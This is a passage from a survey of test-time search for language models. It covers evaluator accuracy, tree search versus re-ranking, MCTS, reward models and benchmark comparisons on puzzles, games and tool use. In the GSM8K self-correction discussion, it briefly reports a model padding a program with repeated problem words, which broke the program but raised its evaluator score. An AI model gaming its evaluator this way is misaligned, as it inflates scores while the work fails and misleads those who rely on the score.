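| GPT-3.5 | tree search | 56.2 | 14.0 | 50.0 |
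| GPT-3.5, shown output | re-ranking | 67.0 | 22.3 | 47.6 |
| GPT-3.5, shown output | iterative correction | 67.5 | 25.0 | 48.4 |
| GPT-3.5, shown output | tree search | 66.0 | 22.7 | 51.0 |
| Perfect | re-ranking | 71.0 | 27.0 | 64.1 |
| Perfect | iterative correction | 76.0 | 32.7 | 66.0 |
| Perfect | tree search | 76.2 | 29.3 | 73.0 |

With GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, neither of the more complex methods significantly beat re-ranking on any task. With a perfect evaluator, tree search significantly beat re-ranking only on Spider. GPT-3.5 just reached 90% accuracy on Spider when shown the output, but tree search with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator still scored a point lower than re-ranking. GPT-4 Turbo had reached 93.8% accuracy on GSM8K, but it cost too much to use in these runs.

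Chen and colleagues report that tree search is 10 to 20 times slower than the other methods. In their timings on Bird with real evaluators, it took about 15 to 23 times as long as re-ranking but only 3 to 10 times as long as iterative correction. Most of the extra time went into completing programs so that the evaluator could score them.

Re-ranking sometimes found the right answer when a more complex method did not. On Spider, the evaluator had scored a wrong program above a correct one in 17 of 28 such failures by tree search and 29 of 37 by iterative correction. In 15 of those 29, iterative correction had already found the right query and then replaced it with a wrong one. On GSM8K, when asked to correct a program, the model sometimes added ordinary prose that repeated words from the problem. The program no longer ran, but its score went up, and accuracy fell to 10.2% when CodeLlama-13B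 judged its own work.

Earlier studies of self-correction, including *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023) by Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, had found similar problems. Chen and colleagues note that some apparent successes of self-correction had depended on checking the reference answer to decide when to stop. Stopping at the first correct answer prevents the model from replacing it with a wrong one.

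### Judging finished runs with newer models

More recent evaluators can help on much harder tasks, at least when they judge finished runs. Kwok, Li and colleagues tested a method called LLM-as-a-Verifier on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks. The method uses a finer scale than usual, repeats each judgement, and assesses separate criteria. When Gemini 2.5 Flash compared pairs of runs, it picked the better one 78.9% of the time. Choosing among five runs by Claude Opus 4.6 in this way raised the success rate from 81.8% to 86.4%.

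That accuracy is well under 90%, but the result fits the simulations by Chen and colleagues, in which every improvement in the evaluator improved re-ranking. A tree search would use the same evaluator many times in a row, with less evidence for each judgment.

The scores can also be too close together to guide a search. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports scores from the same method with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, for 180 runs on 36 tasks where some runs had succeeded and others had failed. 139 of the scores were between 0.45 and 0.55, and none were below 0.34 or above 0.63. Best of n can still work with such scores if their order is right. Depth-first search needs a threshold that separates good branches from bad ones, which would be hard to set when scores are this close. In MCTS, differences of a few hundredths would have little effect compared with the bonus for rarely tried actions,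 unless a designer rescaled the scores or made the bonus very small.

### Judging runs before they finish

In *Probe-and-Resume*, Xu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested search on tasks where an agent controls a computer through a terminal. The version of MCTS they tried did not significantly raise the success rate. They traced this to the evaluator, which they call the critic, and found two reasons why it judged poorly.

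An unfinished run is hard to judge for two reasons. The first is that the agent's record leaves out much of the computer's state. A command may print nothing even though it has changed a dozen files. The second is that a half-finished run contains little evidence of how it will end. At intermediate points, critics ranked continuations only modestly better than chance. Letting them inspect the computer barely helped, which suggests that the lack of evidence about the outcome was the larger problem there.

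An evaluator that is only modestly better than chance will usually lose the right branch in a deep tree. If it picked the better of two branches 60% of the time at each level, it would keep the right branch through five levels only 8% of the time.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose calling the critic only when the agent judges the task finished. The system then makes two working copies, or forks, of the computer, one in its current state and one in its initial state. The critic can read, write and run programs in these copies, including programs that might do damage. If it rejects the work, the agent resumes from where it stopped.

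Suppose an agent has written a script to back up a database. Its record shows that the script ran without an error message, but that is weak evidence that the backup works. In the fork, the critic could delete the database, restore it from the backup and compare the result with the original, which would never be safe on the real computer. This arrangement needs far fewer judgements than scoring every node, but it can't stop a bad run early. The check also comes too late for an action that can't be undone, such as buy[A].

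Poor judgement is only one reason returning to intermediate states can fail. *Returning to Development States* (2026) tested a search over saved copies of a coding agent's whole working environment. On tasks that mainly involved editing files, the search did worse than retrying. Early versions of its selector sometimes treated installing a package, or the agent's own claim to be done, as strong evidence of progress. But the search also had to divide one token budget between the original run and its continuations, and each new agent inherited the files but had to work out for itself how the project and its tests worked.

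A model has more evidence for judging an unfinished plan when the task can produce a provisional answer at each step. *Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) interrupted agents that were looking up documents and made them answer with what they had found so far. Trained models then predicted the quality of those answers from the agent's record, with a correlation above 0.43 (a correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the variation in quality). Predicting how much the next round of searching would help was harder. Even so, stopping early based on these predictions cut the number of rounds by about 11% and kept about 98% of the final quality. Deciding when to stop seems to require less accuracy from the evaluator than choosing between branches does.

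In principle, a researcher can measure the true value of an unfinished run, which is the probability that the agent will succeed from there. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) does this by saving the environment every few steps, then restoring each saved state and having the agent finish the task from it many times. If the success rate drops by at least 25 points between two saved states, the method runs the agent more times from the midpoint to narrow down which step caused the drop.

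This gives a standard for testing an evaluator, but it takes far too much computation to use inside most searches. Telling a branch with a 60% chance of success from one with a 50% chance, with ordinary statistical confidence, takes about 200 complete continuations of each.

### When the environment supplies the score

Exact feedback can replace a model's judgment, but often only at the end of a task. The rules of a game determine which moves are legal and who has won, but not whether an unfinished position is promising. A proof checker can confirm that each step of a proof is valid, even if the step does not help complete the proof. In the Game of 24, arithmetic can check whether a finished expression equals 24, but tree of thoughts used GPT-4 to guess whether the remaining numbers could still make 24.

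This difficulty arose in computer Go long before it did with language models. Evaluating a position was much harder and slower in Go than in chess. As *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts, some programs avoided the problem by playing games out to the end and counting the results. In 2003, Bouzy and Helmstetter found that a program could choose reasonable moves this way without an evaluation function. Programs that used these playouts only to compare immediate moves played modestly well. The breakthrough came in 2006, when Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) combined playouts with a growing tree.

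An agent usually can't try out its actions for real, but it can simulate them. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026), a model predicts the result of each action until the run ends, then scores the predicted outcome. The program carries out only the best-scoring run. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, success on one benchmark rose from 52.4% with one simulated run to 65.9% with two and 78.7% with 16. This is best-of-n sampling with simulated results, so it benefits from scoring complete runs and doesn't have to rank unfinished ones.

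Unit tests give feedback that a search can use before it settles on a final answer. In *Wider or Deeper?* (2025), Inoue, Misaki and colleagues extend repeated sampling with a tree search that uses such feedback to refine earlier attempts. At each point, the search can go wider by sampling a new program or deeper by improving an existing one. According to Wei and colleagues, reported gains from MCTS methods are routinely 10% to 40% over a single greedy answer in mathematics and programming, where reliable checks exist. But a single greedy answer is a weak baseline, and checking several independent samples might produce much of the same gain.

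*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) compares its method with independent attempts (best of n) at equal compute. Its agents worked on 13 research and engineering tasks, some for several days, and could measure the score of their current solution. The method splits one agent into several, each with a copy of its files but an empty chat history. After a fixed period, the agent continues from the copy with the highest score. This raised the average normalized score by 44.4% relative to best of n. Clearing the history may account for some of the gain, since it also frees an agent from its earlier ideas. Still, the result shows that continuing from the best partial solution can beat independent attempts when agents can measure the score.

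### Letting the model write the search program

For tasks with exact rules, the model doesn't have to evaluate unfinished plans itself. In *Thought of Search* (2024), by Katz and colleagues, the language model writes the search code, including functions that list the possible next states and test for a solution. An ordinary program then runs the search without calling the model at every node.

The Game of 24 shows how much this can save. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair allows at most six results, so there are at most 36 first equations. Each can be followed by at most 18 second equations and then 6 third ones, giving at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 complete sequences. A computer can check them all in well under a second, whereas tree of thoughts needed about 276 model calls and still missed a quarter of the puzzles. If its code is correct, an exhaustive program finds a solution whenever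 one exists. A mistake in the code could affect every puzzle, but testing it once on solved examples is easier than checking thousands of separate model judgements.

This approach suits puzzles better than online shopping, because nobody can write a function that returns the contents of a page the agent hasn't opened. Many larger puzzles have too many states for exhaustive search, so their programs would still need a way to choose which states to search first.

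### Training an evaluator for single steps

When no exact rule exists, researchers can train a scorer on examples of good and bad steps. Wei and colleagues distinguish process reward models, which score the steps of a solution, from outcome reward models, which score only the finished answer. Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so some researchers use MCTS to label them automatically. A step gets a high label if many continuations from it succeed.

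These scorers have a mixed record. Cinquin and colleagues' tree searches did no better than best of eight because their trained scorer was least reliable early in a solution. More recent work has mainly reduced the compute such scorers need. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Probing Internal States of Large Language Models*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to judge each step from the generator's internal activity instead of its text. The network has fewer than 10 million parameters, but it matched or outperformed much larger process reward models at judging steps. It needs access to the generator's internal states, so it can't be used with commercial models available only through an online service.

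A trained scorer has helped software agents without a deep search. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* studies environments that a program can't easily save and restore. Its scorer estimates the value of each proposed action, and the agent carries out the best one without exploring further. The scorer also helps choose among complete runs. Together, these two uses doubled the average success rate on the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

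A scorer can also use written criteria. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) uses a beam search in which a model writes a rubric for each round, based on the current partial runs and relevant experience from earlier runs. The search applies the same rubric to every candidate and takes a weighted average of the marks. For example, marks of 1, 0.5 and 0 on criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1 give (3 + 1 + 0) / 6 = 0.67. If two candidates tie, the model writes more criteria to separate them. Sharing a rubric makes the scores easier to compare, but it can't supply evidence missing from an unfinished run.

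Training a scorer on benchmark data may not prepare it for ordinary use. OpenHands (2026), which develops coding agents, tested scorers, called critics, on work for real users. It measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Critics trained only on benchmark data had an AUC of 0.45 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Critics trained on real outcomes did better, reaching 0.69 when they learned from whether the agent's code survived in the project and 0.58 when they learned from whether developers had accepted the proposed change.

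## What structured reasoning adds in planning, games and tool use

The inventors of a search method usually test it on a few tasks that suit it. Finding out where search helps requires running several methods on the same tasks, including tasks where search might fail. *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (Parashar, Olson and colleagues, 2025) does this with Sys2Bench, a set of eleven tasks in arithmetic, logic, general knowledge, combinatorial puzzles and planning.

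They tested five ordinary models: Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. They ran each one separately with a chain of thought, a vote over five chains, and tree of thoughts (ToT). They implemented ToT as a beam search that kept five states per level, or ten in planning tasks, and went up to 20 levels deep. Reasoning via planning (RAP), in which the model predicts the result of each action, needs the model's token probabilities, so they ran it only on the smallest Llama. They gave two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, a plain prompt without examples.

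### Planning and puzzles

The table shows the percentage of problems that the largest Llama and o1 each solved. In bin packing, the model must fit items of different weights into as few bins as possible. The planning tasks are finding a time for a meeting, arranging a trip around the available flights, rearranging blocks (Blocksworld) and unscrambling a small Rubik's Cube.

| Task | Llama 405B, vote over five chains | Llama 405B, ToT | o1, plain prompt |
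|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 6.0 | 69.0 | 73.0 |
| Bin packing | 64.0 | 81.0 | 99.0 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 78.5 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Rubik's Cube | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 97.5 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Trip planning | 34.3 | 29.5 | 58.3 |
| Meeting times | 45.6 | 40.0 | 90.0 |
| Blocksworld | 52.1 | 19.9 | 99.2 |

ToT beat a vote over five reasoning chains by a wide margin on the two combinatorial puzzles and performed about the same on general knowledge and arithmetic. The vote is a weak baseline in the Game of 24, where a program can check every answer. On three of the four planning tasks, ToT did worse than the vote, even though voting is a much simpler method.

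With a plain prompt, o1 matched or beat both methods on every task in the table, and o1-mini solved 77% of the Game of 24 puzzles. Both models are now obsolete, and Parashar and colleagues put the running cost of reasoning models such as these at up to 60 times that of ordinary ones. On the ProntoQA logic puzzles, however, o1 scored 74%, while GPT-4o scored 91.8% with a chain of thought and 32.8% with ToT. ProntoQA answers counted as correct only if the reasoning was also right, which may have penalized models that skipped steps.

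The Game of 24 and Blocksworld gave almost opposite results across the five ordinary models.

| Model | Game of 24, one chain | Game of 24, ToT | Blocksworld, vote | Blocksworld, ToT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 6 | 1 | 4.5 | 13.9 |
| Llama 70B | 8 | 59 | 30.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama 405B | 7 | 69 | 52.1 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13 | 42 | 21.2 | 23.1 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 62 | 41.5 | 12.4 |

In the Game of 24, ToT helped every model except the smallest, which was too weak to judge the next steps. In Blocksworld, it helped the smallest model, made little difference to GPT-4o-mini and hurt the other three. Oddly, Llama 8B did three times as well as Llama 70B with the same method. This may be because the program ranked states by token probabilities for the 8B model but asked the other models to rate them from 1 to 10.

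RAP did far better than ToT in Blocksworld. With Llama 8B, it solved 46.8% of the problems, while a single chain of thought solved 3.5%. Parashar and colleagues credit RAP's predictions of where the blocks will be after each move. The original version of RAP also considered only legal moves and rewarded goal conditions already met. If the Sys2Bench version did too, that probably explains part of its lead over ToT.

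With Llama 405B, the benefit of ToT faded once a Blocksworld or trip-planning problem needed more than about four levels of search, and on longer problems ToT did worse than a single chain of thought. Parashar and colleagues suggest that the model tends to pick certain steps whether or not they are good, and that the resulting errors build up with each level. A Game of 24 puzzle takes only three equations, so such errors have less room to build up.

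### What the searches cost

Parashar and colleagues also counted the tokens that Llama 8B generated. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with thousands of tokens in brackets.

| Method | Blocksworld | Game of 24 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 3.5 (32) | 6.0 (8) | 79.8 (19) |
| Vote over five chains | 4.5 (170) | 6.0 (40) | 86.7 (240) |
| ToT | 13.9 (1,100) | 1.0 (36,000) | 60.0 (4,400) |
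| RAP | 46.8 (490) | 1.0 (15,000) | 87.3 (9,900) |

They describe these token counts as "per task", which probably means per test set. A chain of thought for one Game of 24 puzzle wouldn't take 8,000 tokens, but 80 tokens for each of 100 puzzles would be about right. If so, ToT generated about 360,000 tokens per puzzle and solved 1% of the puzzles. On GSM8K, RAP used about 40 times as many tokens as the vote and gained 0.6 points. The extra tokens produced a large improvement only in Blocksworld, where RAP used fewer than half as many as ToT.

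The Sys2Bench version of ToT, run with GPT-4o, cost about $60 for 100 games, or 60 cents per game. At GPT-4o's prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the corrected token counts from the original ToT experiments would have cost about 9 cents per game. The Sys2Bench version also solved fewer games, 62% compared with 74% for GPT-4 in 2023.

### Games against an opponent

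An opponent makes planning harder, because a good-looking move may allow a strong reply. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GTBench*, had language models play ten games and choose their moves in four ways: a direct prompt, a chain of thought, a vote over five chains, and ToT with three candidate answers and three evaluations. Each pair of players met in 50 matches, and each side moved first in half of them. The score was

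(own points − opponent's points) / (own points + opponent's points)

In games with a winner and a loser, a win earned 1 point and a draw 0.5. A player with 30 wins and 20 losses scores 0.2, and one that loses every match scores −1.

The main opponent was a conventional program that used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) with 1,000 simulations. In tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Nim and the board game Breakthrough, the language models scored about −1 against it whichever method they used. These games have no chance or hidden information, so an accurate search can find nearly perfect moves. In most games with dice, cards or secret bids, the models scored close to 0, about level with the conventional players.

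More elaborate reasoning didn't reliably help against weaker opponents either. Against an opponent that moved at random, only a small Mistral model improved substantially with a chain of thought, and the other models tended to get worse with the more elaborate methods. Against GPT-3.5 with a direct prompt, a chain of thought raised Llama-3-70B's average score from 0.04 to 0.07, left GPT-4 at 0.13 and lowered CodeLlama-34B from −0.01 to −0.09. Turning one loss in 50 matches into a win would raise the average score by more than Llama gained.

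Duan and colleagues examined 157 of GPT-4's turns for errors. In 45% of the cases they classified, GPT-4 had a sensible plan but chose a move that didn't carry it out. In Breakthrough, for instance, it planned to stop a frontal attack but moved pieces at the back that couldn't reach the attackers. In 33%, it overlooked a position where one player could win or lose immediately. A program that knows the rules can catch every immediate win by trying each legal move.

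Tree search works in these games, since the program that beat the models used it. That program had the exact rules and could simulate games to their end, whereas ToT relied on the model's own evaluations of a few candidate moves.

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) extended GTBench and tested much stronger reasoning models, but included no ToT players. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 played Nim perfectly and tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, but none won any of its ten Connect Four games against MCTS with 5,000 simulations. They made an average of 10.3 moves before losing, while perfect play lasts at least 20 moves per player. Ten games is a small sample, so a model that wins none could still have a true win rate of up to 28%.

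A reasoning model may look ahead in its chain of thought and then fail to use what it finds. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the tree of moves and replies in models' written reasoning, then tested which decision rule best predicted the move they made. The models' choices did not reflect the deeper parts of their search. External search avoids this problem because a program passes the value of every later position back up the tree by a fixed rule, which is an advantage if those values are accurate.

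Rada and Lisý instead had the model review its moves one by one after each game and, from time to time, condense these reviews into a short list of strategic rules for later games. This improved GPT-5 nano's play in tic-tac-toe without search or retraining.

### Tool use under a budget

Repeating an attempt takes more work when it includes tool calls, because the agent has to look everything up again and read the results. In *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, Simhadri (2026) measured whether the extra attempts were worthwhile. The agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a ReAct prompt, used Wikipedia to answer HotpotQA questions and check Fever claims, and a calculator to solve GSM8K problems.

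Simhadri compared a single run with four ways of spending more:

- Revision has the model check its finished run and correct the answer without new tool calls.
- Voting takes the most common answer from three runs.
- Synthesis has the model read three runs and write a combined answer.
- Reflexion makes up to seven attempts, with a written plan after each failure.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three repetitions, with thousands of tokens per question in brackets.

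| Method | HotpotQA | Fever | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ReAct run | 38.3 (9.2) | 62.2 (3.5) | 75.7 (3.7) |
| Revision | 39.2 (12.4) | 63.7 (6.0) | 85.9 (4.8) |
| Voting | 44.4 (27.8) | 63.3 (10.8) | 79.2 (11.4) |
| Synthesis | 42.8 (35.4) | 66.7 (15.0) | 87.7 (13.9) |
| Reflexion | 46.0 (46.6) | 78.4 (18.7) | 84.7 (5.7) |

Reflexion's figures are too favourable because the program stopped retrying as soon as an answer matched the reference. An agent in real use has no reference answer, so it would make more attempts and sometimes abandon a correct answer.

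Simhadri concludes that extra samples help much more with reasoning than with tool use, because repeated searches tend to find the same evidence and repeat the same mistakes. The synthesis results support this, with gains of 12.0 points on GSM8K and about 4.5 on each lookup task, but voting gained more on HotpotQA (6.1 points) than on GSM8K (3.5). The GSM8K baseline is also suspiciously low. Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, scored 95.5% in Sys2Bench with an ordinary chain of thought, so revision and synthesis may partly have recovered accuracy lost by using the ReAct format.

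Someone paying for the model may care more about the cost of each correct answer than about accuracy. On HotpotQA, a single run used about 24,000 tokens per correct answer, compared with 63,000 for voting and 101,000 for Reflexion.

Ghoshal and Al-Bustami (2026), in *When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?*, also measured elapsed time. They compared a direct prompt with an agent that writes a plan, carries it out with tools, and then either answers or revises the plan. In one task, Event-QA, the model answers factual questions about events. In the other, it writes persuasive replies to posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinion.

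| Task and model | Direct prompt | With planning and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Event-QA, GPT-4o | 47.5% in 8 s | 67.5% in 317 s |
| Event-QA, GPT-4o-mini | 35% in 7 s | 55% in 84 s |
| ChangeMyView, GPT-4o | 70% in 6 s | 40% in 21–27 s |
| ChangeMyView, GPT-4o-mini | 75% in 6 s | 50% in 150–216 s |

Each percentage is based on only 40 examples, and Ghoshal and Al-Bustami had tuned the system on half of them. GPT-4o's 20-point gain on Event-QA therefore means eight more correct answers. The researchers also added planning and tools at the same time, so the gain may come entirely from looking up facts in DBpedia, a public database. GPT-4o-mini did best with a simpler tool, a search of Wikipedia.

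The planning agent's losses on ChangeMyView are weak evidence that its arguments were less persuasive. A reply counted as correct if it shared enough words with a reply that a person had written. The agent was instructed to answer succinctly and name its sources, which could have reduced the overlap even if its arguments were just as persuasive.

### Long plans with many tools

Planning twenty or more tool calls in a row is harder than planning a few Wikipedia searches. *ML-Tool-Bench* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 61 tools for loading, cleaning and preparing data, and for training a model and making predictions. The tasks were 15 challenges from Kaggle, a data-science competition website. An agent's score was the percentile its predictions would have reached on the competition's leaderboard, where higher is better.

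They compared ReAct, language agent tree search (LATS) and three versions of MCTS. In LATS, a model scores the unfinished runs, while the three MCTS versions get their scores from a program:

- With outcome rewards, the program gives credit only for a trained model or a valid set of predictions.
- With shaped rewards, it gives credit at each of ten stages, for instance when no missing values remain in the data.
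- Hierarchical MCTS runs a separate search for each stage and offers the agent only the tools that the stage needs.

Each method had ten attempts at every challenge. The table gives medians over the 15 challenges, except for costs, which are totals for 50 runs on five challenges with the cheaper model.

| Method | Valid runs, GPT-4o | Percentile, GPT-4o | Valid runs, GPT-4.1-mini | Percentile, GPT-4.1-mini | Cost, GPT-4.1-mini |
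|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 60% | 0.6 | 30% | 0 | $7.08 |
| LATS | 60% | 7.2 | 20% | 0 | $75.02 |
| MCTS, outcome rewards | 60% | 7.1 | 10% | 0 | $12.86 |
| MCTS, shaped rewards | 80% | 9.4 | 70% | 14.4 | $18.59 |
| Hierarchical MCTS | 70% | 17.1 | 80% | 16.3 | $22.42 |

LATS cost over ten times as much as ReAct and did no better with GPT-4.1-mini, though it did somewhat better with GPT-4o. In one failed run, a branch had successfully trained a model, but the evaluator gave higher scores to unproductive branches. Chittepu and colleagues blame inconsistent scoring, which they say gets worse as messages and data accumulate in the prompt.

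Outcome rewards were exact, but with GPT-4.1-mini they produced even fewer valid runs than LATS. The reward came only after 20 correct steps, too late to guide the earlier ones. The program also ran no simulations beyond the current node, because they would have cost too much, so most of the tree received no reward.

Performance also fell when hierarchical MCTS had all 61 tools available at every stage. In a separate test on five challenges, its share of valid runs dropped from 80% to 30%, and its median percentile from 21.1 to 0.

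These results don't show that the tree itself was necessary. The MCTS agents received written explanations when a stage failed, but ReAct and LATS did not. Chittepu and colleagues never tested a ReAct agent with the same explanations, stage checks and restricted tools, and such an agent might have achieved much of the gain for less money.

A simpler approach also beat every search method. On six challenges with Kaggle's original data, an agent that wrote ordinary Python code and revised it up to ten times reached a median percentile of 32.5, compared with 20.8 for hierarchical MCTS and 0 for ReAct with tools. The coding agent was free to use any technique, and the model may have seen solutions to these challenges in training. Still, someone who only wants good predictions would do better with the coding agent.

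### Which tasks suit search

The table sorts some of these tasks by the features that might determine whether search helps.

| Task | Choices at each step | Steps | Feedback before the end | Result of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | at most 36 | 3 | model's judgement, easy to get right | large gain, except with the smallest model |
| Blocksworld | few | up to 12 or so | model's judgement (ToT), predicted positions (RAP) | ToT mostly lost, RAP gained |
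| Trip planning | many | up to 20 | model's judgement | little gain or a loss |
| Connect Four | at most 7 | up to 21 per player | model's judgement | ToT lost to a conventional search |
| Kaggle, LATS | 61 tools, many settings | 20 or more | model's judgement | small gain or none |
| Kaggle, shaped MCTS | 61 tools, many settings | 20 or more | exact check at each stage | clear gain |

Early and accurate feedback is the feature that best fits the results. The Kaggle challenges are the most direct evidence, because LATS and MCTS with shaped rewards searched over the same choices in plans of the same length. The model can also provide the feedback itself. In the Game of 24, a capable model can usually recognize a dead end by trying the few sums that remain.

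Even when there are few legal actions, choosing well can be hard. Connect Four offers at most seven moves per turn, but a move's value may not be apparent until many turns later. Having many possible actions causes two different problems. Li and Tao (2026) found in *LiTS* that when the possible actions are unlimited, search suffers mainly because the model proposes too little variety, and that the quality of the scores matters less. In the tests on Kaggle challenges, however, agents did better with fewer tools to choose from. The same agent might have both problems, picking an irrelevant tool and then proposing five nearly identical ways to use it. But the claim that scores matter less is hard to reconcile with how much shaped rewards improved on LATS.

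ToT did worse on long plans in Sys2Bench, while shaped and hierarchical MCTS handled more than 20 tool calls. This is probably because checking each stage turns one long plan into several short ones. Someone has to know the stages in advance, as data scientists do for a Kaggle challenge but nobody does for Connect Four.

The evidence is thin and inconsistent for tasks with vague feedback. Wei and colleagues report that search typically adds little to strong simple baselines in open-ended writing. Tree of thoughts improved the creative passages in the original experiments, but the model that judged the passages had also helped choose them.

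Even with exact feedback, search may add little when a strong model already solves most problems without it. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) tested models on proofs about software, which the program Lean checks exactly. Using a plain loop of attempts and corrections, GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 problems and 87.1% of a hard subset. With the same loop, GPT-5.4-mini solved only 17.7% of that subset, and raising its limit from 10 to 50 rounds added just three solutions. Search therefore has more room to help the smaller model.

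None of these comparisons tests actions that an agent can't undo. The plans in Sys2Bench exist only as text, a game program simulates its moves on a copy of the board, and ML-Tool-Bench stores each branch's data separately so that a bad call can't affect other branches. The closest evidence comes from the WebArena tests by Dihan and colleagues, where tree search helped only after they added rules for risky actions and safer backtracking.

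An agent can also score possible actions without building a tree. For the household game ALFWorld, *ReflexGrad* (2025) adapts ToT so that the model proposes three actions, scores them and carries out the highest-scoring one. This works even when actions can't be undone, but the agent can't go back after a bad choice.

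## Whether gains from one method carry over to others

Tree of thoughts (ToT) helped most models in the Game of 24 but hurt most of them in Blocksworld, so a gain on one task may not appear on another. Other questions about carry-over are whether a model that does well with one method also does well with another, whether two methods that each help would help more together, and whether developers can train the benefit of a search into a single chain of thought, which would make the search unnecessary.

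### From one method to another

A good score with a chain of thought does not reliably predict a good score with ToT. On the ProntoQA logic puzzles, GPT-4o fell from 91.8% to 32.8% with ToT, and Llama 70B scored 88.4% with a vote over five chains but 24.2% with ToT. Parashar and colleagues describe the same pattern in arithmetic, but their results there are mixed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ToT lowered the smallest Llama's score by 20 points but Llama 70B's by only four. On AQuA, which has multiple-choice algebra problems, ToT scored higher than a single chain with Llama 405B (85.8% to 78.0%) and GPT-4o-mini (81.1% to 73.6%), and slightly lower with GPT-4o (78.0% to 79.9%).

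They attribute the losses to the models' weakness at checking their own steps. A chain of thought depends on the model's first choice at each step, while a search also depends on its judgement of the alternatives. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model's first choice is right 95% of the time. A single chain then gets all five right 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Now suppose a search has the model list three options for each step, one of them right, and keeps only the evaluator's pick. If the evaluator picks the right option 85% of the time, the search succeeds 44% of the time (0.85⁵). On a harder problem, where the model's first choice is right only half the time, a chain would succeed 3% of the time, while the search would still succeed 44% of the time if the evaluator stayed as accurate.

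This kind of search helps when a model judges steps better than it writes them. In the Game of 24, most of GPT-4's chains of thought failed at the first equation, but it could often tell whether the remaining numbers would make 24. Logic puzzles may be the reverse, because a model can easily write a valid deduction, but deductions are hard to rank when several are valid and only one leads towards the answer.

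The ranking of the models also changes with the method. On StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o scored 79.2% and Llama 70B 61.5% with a chain of thought, but with ToT GPT-4o scored 73.5% and Llama 70B 82.0%. In Blocksworld, the rank correlation between the five ordinary models' scores with a vote and with ToT is −0.1, so a model's rank under one method is almost no help in predicting its rank under the other. The rank correlation between a single chain and ToT in the Game of 24 is 0.3. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, but a strong relationship would probably have shown.

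### Using methods together

Early results were mixed on whether methods keep their gains when combined. With PaLM on GSM8K, using examples and a chain of thought together gained 44.4 points, more than the 35.9-point sum of their separate gains. But adding examples gained only 4.3 points when the answer came from a vote over several chains, compared with 13.9 points when it came from a single chain.

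Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, tested combinations of methods on three small reasoning models, using questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. They set a minimum number of reasoning tokens per call and inserted the word "Wait" if a model stopped before reaching it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four ways of using 24,000 reasoning tokens, with 2024 results before the slash and 2025 results after it.

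| Use of the tokens | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long chain | 66.7 / 60.0 | 60.0 / 53.3 | 40.0 / 33.3 |
| Three chains and a vote | 63.3 / 60.0 | 66.7 / 53.3 | 36.7 / 46.7 |
| Answer, feedback, revision | 60.0 / 66.7 | 70.0 / 46.7 | 30.0 / 33.3 |
| Three attempts, then a combined answer | 80.0 / 73.3 | 70.0 / 53.3 | 40.0 / 33.3 |

Iacobacci and colleagues recommend self-consistency and reflection over simply thinking for longer, but these figures give little support for either. Averaged over the six columns, self-consistency scored 2.2 points higher than one long chain of reasoning, and reflection scored 1.1 points lower. Having the model combine its attempts scored 6.1 points higher, but all of that gain came from the two Qwen models. The tests are also very small. The 2025 scores differ by multiples of 6.7 points, which implies only 15 questions,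 so the 13-point lead for Qwen3-8B in that column is a difference of two questions.

The gains from voting and from longer reasoning overlap. Qwen3-8B scored 46.7% on the 2024 questions with one chain of 4,000 tokens and 70.0% with a vote over three such chains. A single chain of 12,000 tokens scored 66.7%, one question fewer than the vote. Voting therefore seems to add a lot when the chain length is fixed, but little when the total number of tokens is fixed. For the same reason, multiplying the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues estimated for separate methods could overstate their combined gain.

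Adding another method can undo a gain. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers and started again after rejecting one, its score with 4,000 tokens per attempt rose from 46.7% to 66.7%. When it instead wrote feedback on a rejected answer and revised it, the score was 40.0%. Iacobacci and colleagues note that the judge accepted most first answers, which limits the effect of feedback, but this should have limited the plain retries too.

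These experiments did not include a tree search. But language agent tree search did worse than plain short reasoning in most of the tests by Yan and colleagues, while voting over complete answers improved DeepSeek-R1's score on AIME 2024. On this limited evidence, reasoning models benefit more from voting over complete answers than from tree search.

### Training a search into a single chain

A developer who trains a model on the results of searches runs those searches once instead of on every question. The main approaches differ in how much of the search the trained model still writes out.

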